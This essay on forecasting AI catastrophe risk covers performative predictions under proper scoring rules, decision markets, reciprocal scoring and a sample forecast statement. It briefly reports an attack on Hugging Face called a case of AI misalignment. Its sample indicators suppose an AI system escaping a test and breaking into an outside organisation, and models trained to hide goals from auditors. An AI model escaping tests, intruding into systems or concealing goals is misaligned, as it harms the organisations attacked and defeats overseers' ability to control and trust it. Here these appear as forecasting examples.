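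Here, exaggerating the risk makes the world safer. If the risk starts higher and responds less to warnings, the same rule can reward understating it, which makes the world more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 90% for any published figure up to 50%, and falls by 0.6 points for each point above that. The self-consistent figure is 75%, but a forecaster gets the best score by publishing 68%, which leaves the risk at 79%. The Brier score rewards forecasters for making the outcome more certain, and once a catastrophe is more likely than not, raising the risk does that.

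### Why other proper rules have the same problem

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. For every scoring rule that makes honesty the single best policy when forecasts don't affect outcomes, they can construct a response function whose only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. They also showed that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

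A forecaster can score better by publishing a slightly inaccurate forecast. If the forecaster in the first example publishes 26% instead of the self-consistent 25%, the risk falls to 24.4%. The forecast is now wrong by 1.6 points, which adds only about 0.0003 to the expected penalty because the penalty is the square of the error. But the lower risk also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the expected penalty by about 0.003, roughly ten times as much. An honest forecast would score best only if the forecast had no influence on the risk at that point, or if the self-consistent figure were exactly 50%, where a small change in the risk hardly affects how predictable the outcome is.

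Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that, with the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the realized risk by at most its distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of its influence on the risk. In the first example, 32% is 18 points from 50%, and each one-point change in the published forecast moves the risk by 0.6 points. The limit is therefore 0.6 × 18, or about 11 points, which is the gap between 32% and 21%.

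The limit is tiny for most researchers, about half a point for one of the 59 survey respondents in the earlier example. Oesterheld and colleagues found something similar for prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. If each trader has little weight, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent. The Brier score is therefore a problem mainly for a very prominent forecaster, or for an official forecast that a government acts on.

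Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rules can make the best forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent. But these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which the researchers describe as paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, even this partial solution is impossible, so it would not work for a question that separates extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither.

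*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. It is hard to see what an auditor could inspect for human extinction. The more practical remedies change the question forecasters answer or what their answers are scored against.

### Scoring conditional estimates

A forecaster can give a separate probability of catastrophe for each level of response, and a judge can then score only the probability for the level that occurred. The researcher from the first section would submit 8% with an adequate response and 40% without one. Both estimates stay accurate however people react to them, unless alarm also changes the risk at a given level of response, for example by setting off an AI race.

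*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that conditional estimates also show which response each forecaster has assumed without saying so. These estimates can avoid the vague baselines that Ord complains about if the forecaster picks a condition that anyone can check.

The difficulty starts when the forecasts help to decide which condition comes about. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999, in which people bet on the result of each option, the decision maker picks an option, and the bets on the others are void. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm later noticed that this can reward lying. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market considers more likely to make a profit:

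| | Market's current forecast of a profit | What the expert believes |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

The market pays the last expert for improving its forecasts. If the expert honestly lowers the forecast for solar to 33%, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they agreed with the market about wind. But the expert could also falsely claim that wind has no chance. The company then builds solar, which is the worse investment. The false forecast about wind becomes void, and the expert earns an expected reward of 2/9 for correcting the forecast about solar.

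Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker can give experts a reason to be honest again by choosing at random, with some chance of picking every option. Suppose the company takes the favoured option 90% of the time and the other 10%, and divides each reward by the probability of the option it chose. An honest expert now expects 2/9, or 0.22, because the reward is multiplied by ten in the rare cases where the company builds solar. A lying expert expects the same 0.22 from solar but loses an average of 0.32 for the false claim about wind, and so does worse than an honest one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters also have to trust that the decision maker could choose any of the options.

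A company can tolerate occasionally building the wrong power plant, but a government that wanted honest forecasts about AI would have to let a lottery decide whether to leave the danger without an adequate response. On the researcher's figures, a 10% chance of leaving it that way would raise the risk from 8% to 11.2%, and no government should accept about 3 extra percentage points of existential risk to keep its advisers honest. It could cut the chance to 1%, but it would then have to multiply the rewards in that rare case by 100, and nobody would be left to pay if the catastrophe happened.

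Even honest conditional forecasts can mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the Covid pandemic. A forecaster may be sure that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an outbreak is bad.

An AI treaty could look harmful for the same reason. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. If it is very dangerous, the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and a treaty would cut it to 20%. If it is fairly safe, the risk is 10%, and a treaty would cut it to 4%. Governments sign in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. The risk given a treaty is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4% = 18.4%, and the risk without one is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compares them will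 conclude that the treaty adds 4.4 points of risk, when it removes three fifths of the risk in either case.

Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same, which is what the minister needs to know. But nobody can observe what would have happened under the choice the government didn't make, so the forecasters need a score that doesn't depend on the outcome.

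### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into separate groups, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100 or a policy that nobody will try.

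It isn't obvious that rewarding forecasters for matching each other rewards the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, only 500 million is worth submitting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the stable "Schelling point", the answer people settle on when they can't talk to each other.

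Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would have answers within weeks. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy. Another could win them for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group got its prizes by lottery. The researchers measured errors relative to the control group's average, so a more negative number means better forecasts:

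| Group | Median error, main forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as rewarding them for predicting actual outcomes. It worked slightly less well when the researchers also counted people's estimates of the uncertainty around each forecast. Both incentives clearly worked better than no incentive. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American Covid deaths under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations look sensible in hindsight.

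The first study is good evidence that the method gets people to put in effort. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters had years of practice on questions like the price of oil, and the method can't make a group more accurate than its knowledge allows. If both groups underestimate how far governments will respond to AI, a forecaster who makes the same mistake still gets a perfect score.

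Another weakness is that someone who has read an obscure article may leave it out of a forecast because the other group won't know about it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't help when the information is secret. An employee who knows of an unpublished safety failure at an AI company would lose points by taking it into account, though it might be the most valuable information anyone in the tournament had. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers have to keep membership anonymous.

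In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed using the method for long-range forecasts of catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held later that year, used it for questions whose answers would come too late to score. AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Participants also predicted what each group would answer.

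Under reciprocal scoring, an expert's best answer depends on the reference group. Experts should say 3% if they are scored on matching other experts and 0.38% if they are scored on matching the superforecasters, whatever they privately believe. Even if everyone predicted both medians perfectly, the two groups would still disagree eightfold. Reciprocal scoring removes the reward for making the outcome more predictable, since the outcome no longer enters the score, but it can't show which group understands AI.

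### Scoring the parts

Some of the beliefs behind a catastrophe estimate are about the next few years, and anyone can score forecasts of those in the usual way. For example, a researcher who gives an adequate response a 75% chance must have expectations about safety budgets, laws, accidents and technical results. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) recommends a similar approach for decision markets. If forecasters predict measurable stand-ins for the final result, their scores don't depend on which option the decision maker picks, so the decision maker doesn't have to pick at random.

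A few people in the field already publish such records. In December 2024, the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, which covers AI, registered 11 predictions for the end of 2025. Five were about benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), four about the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, one about revenue, and one about how much the public would care about AI. The predictions were somewhat too high for the benchmark scores and far too low for revenue.

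The largest exercise of this kind is AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Kokotajlo's group marked its own scenario. For each quantity, the group worked out how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace:

| | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
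|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI Futures Project's 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first to keep that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The group also graded the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group disclosed all this, but an outside judge with rules fixed in advance would have had fewer such choices to make.

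These grades measure how fast AI is advancing, not how dangerous it is. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. A slower pace would leave more time to respond, but it wouldn't show whether superintelligence would turn against people. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

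In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the attack on Hugging Face was a more egregious case of misalignment than anything *AI 2027* had described for that year. A year or two earlier, he would have said that alignment was going better than he had expected and governance worse. Now he said nearly the opposite, partly because the Trump administration had proved more willing to stand up to AI companies than he expected. These judgments bear on the catastrophe estimate much more directly than revenue does, because they concern the danger and the response to it. But he was comparing events with his memory of his expectations, and without numbers written down beforehand, nobody can say how wrong he was.

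Forecasts about the response are no harder to write than forecasts about benchmarks. Kokotajlo would like the American government to track AI chips, protect whistleblowers and limit the share of computing power that companies use for research. A forecast could state whether the government will have done each of these things by a given date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but calls for clearer definitions and predictions of what should happen along the way.

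A researcher can forecast intermediate events accurately and still be wrong about the overall risk of catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Similarly, two researchers might both correctly predict a treaty but disagree about whether it makes anyone safer.

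It also takes around 100 questions to reliably tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. And forecasters can influence some of the parts they predict. The head of a safety team who predicts that the team will double in size can improve their score by hiring, so somebody else should make that forecast.

### A model statement

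A researcher could combine these remedies in one published statement. The one below uses the three-level example from earlier, which also adds up to 16%. The numbers are only illustrations. It sorts the future by the strongest measure in force on 31 December 2029, or on the day of a catastrophe if that comes sooner:

| Level of response | Probability | Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Share of the total |
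|---|---|---|---|
| *Weak* (the baseline): neither of the measures below | 25% | 36% | 9 points |
| *Partial*: an American law requires outside inspectors to approve the most capable models before release, but there is no treaty | 50% | 12% | 6 points |
| *Strong*: a treaty between the United States and China limits the training of such models and lets inspectors into data centres | 25% | 4% | 1 point |

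The baseline risk is 36%, and readers can see exactly which assumptions about 2029 it is based on. Each risk accounts for what the researcher expects people to do after that date.

The statement also needs a figure for someone deciding whether to sign the treaty. The risk at the strong level may be low partly for reasons other than the treaty, so the researcher might add that if the two countries signed it tomorrow and nothing else changed, the risk would be 6%, not 4%.

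Finally, the researcher lists some dated indicators and says how each would change the 16%:

| Indicator | Probability | Total risk if it happens | Total risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, an independent investigation confirms that another AI system has escaped a test and broken into an outside organisation | 60% | 18% | 13% |
| By the end of 2028, a named annual count finds at least twice as many technical safety researchers as at the start of 2027 | 50% | 15% | 17% |
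| By the end of 2029, outside auditors find the hidden goal in at least nine out of ten models that other researchers have secretly trained to have one | 30% | 9% | 19% |

Readers can check the arithmetic on the day of publication. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, as in 0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 13% = 16%. The changes can't be added across rows, because an incident might itself lead to more hiring or a new law.

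By early 2030, a judge could score all three indicators and the probabilities of the three levels. For the levels, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors. If the response is partial, the researcher scores 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375, which is better than the 0.667 of someone who gave each level a one-in-three chance. If it is weak or strong, the researcher scores 0.875, which is worse. Publishing the forecasts would hardly distort these scores unless the researcher was famous enough to affect whether the law passed.

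Nobody could score the 36%, 12%, 4% or 6% estimates by then. A second panel could estimate the same four risks, giving the researcher a reciprocal score within weeks, but that score would measure agreement, not accuracy. Asking many researchers for such statements would help compare them but wouldn't add evidence about the world. If all 59 respondents to the February 2026 survey answered these questions, they would be forecasting the same few events, so the members of a group that did well might all have been lucky on those events. A fair comparison would need dozens more indicators.

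The statement also commits the researcher to a new estimate. If the response is partial at the end of 2029, the weak and strong cases no longer apply, and the total should move from 16% to about 12%, adjusted for what the indicators have shown. A researcher who still says 16% would have to explain what else had changed.
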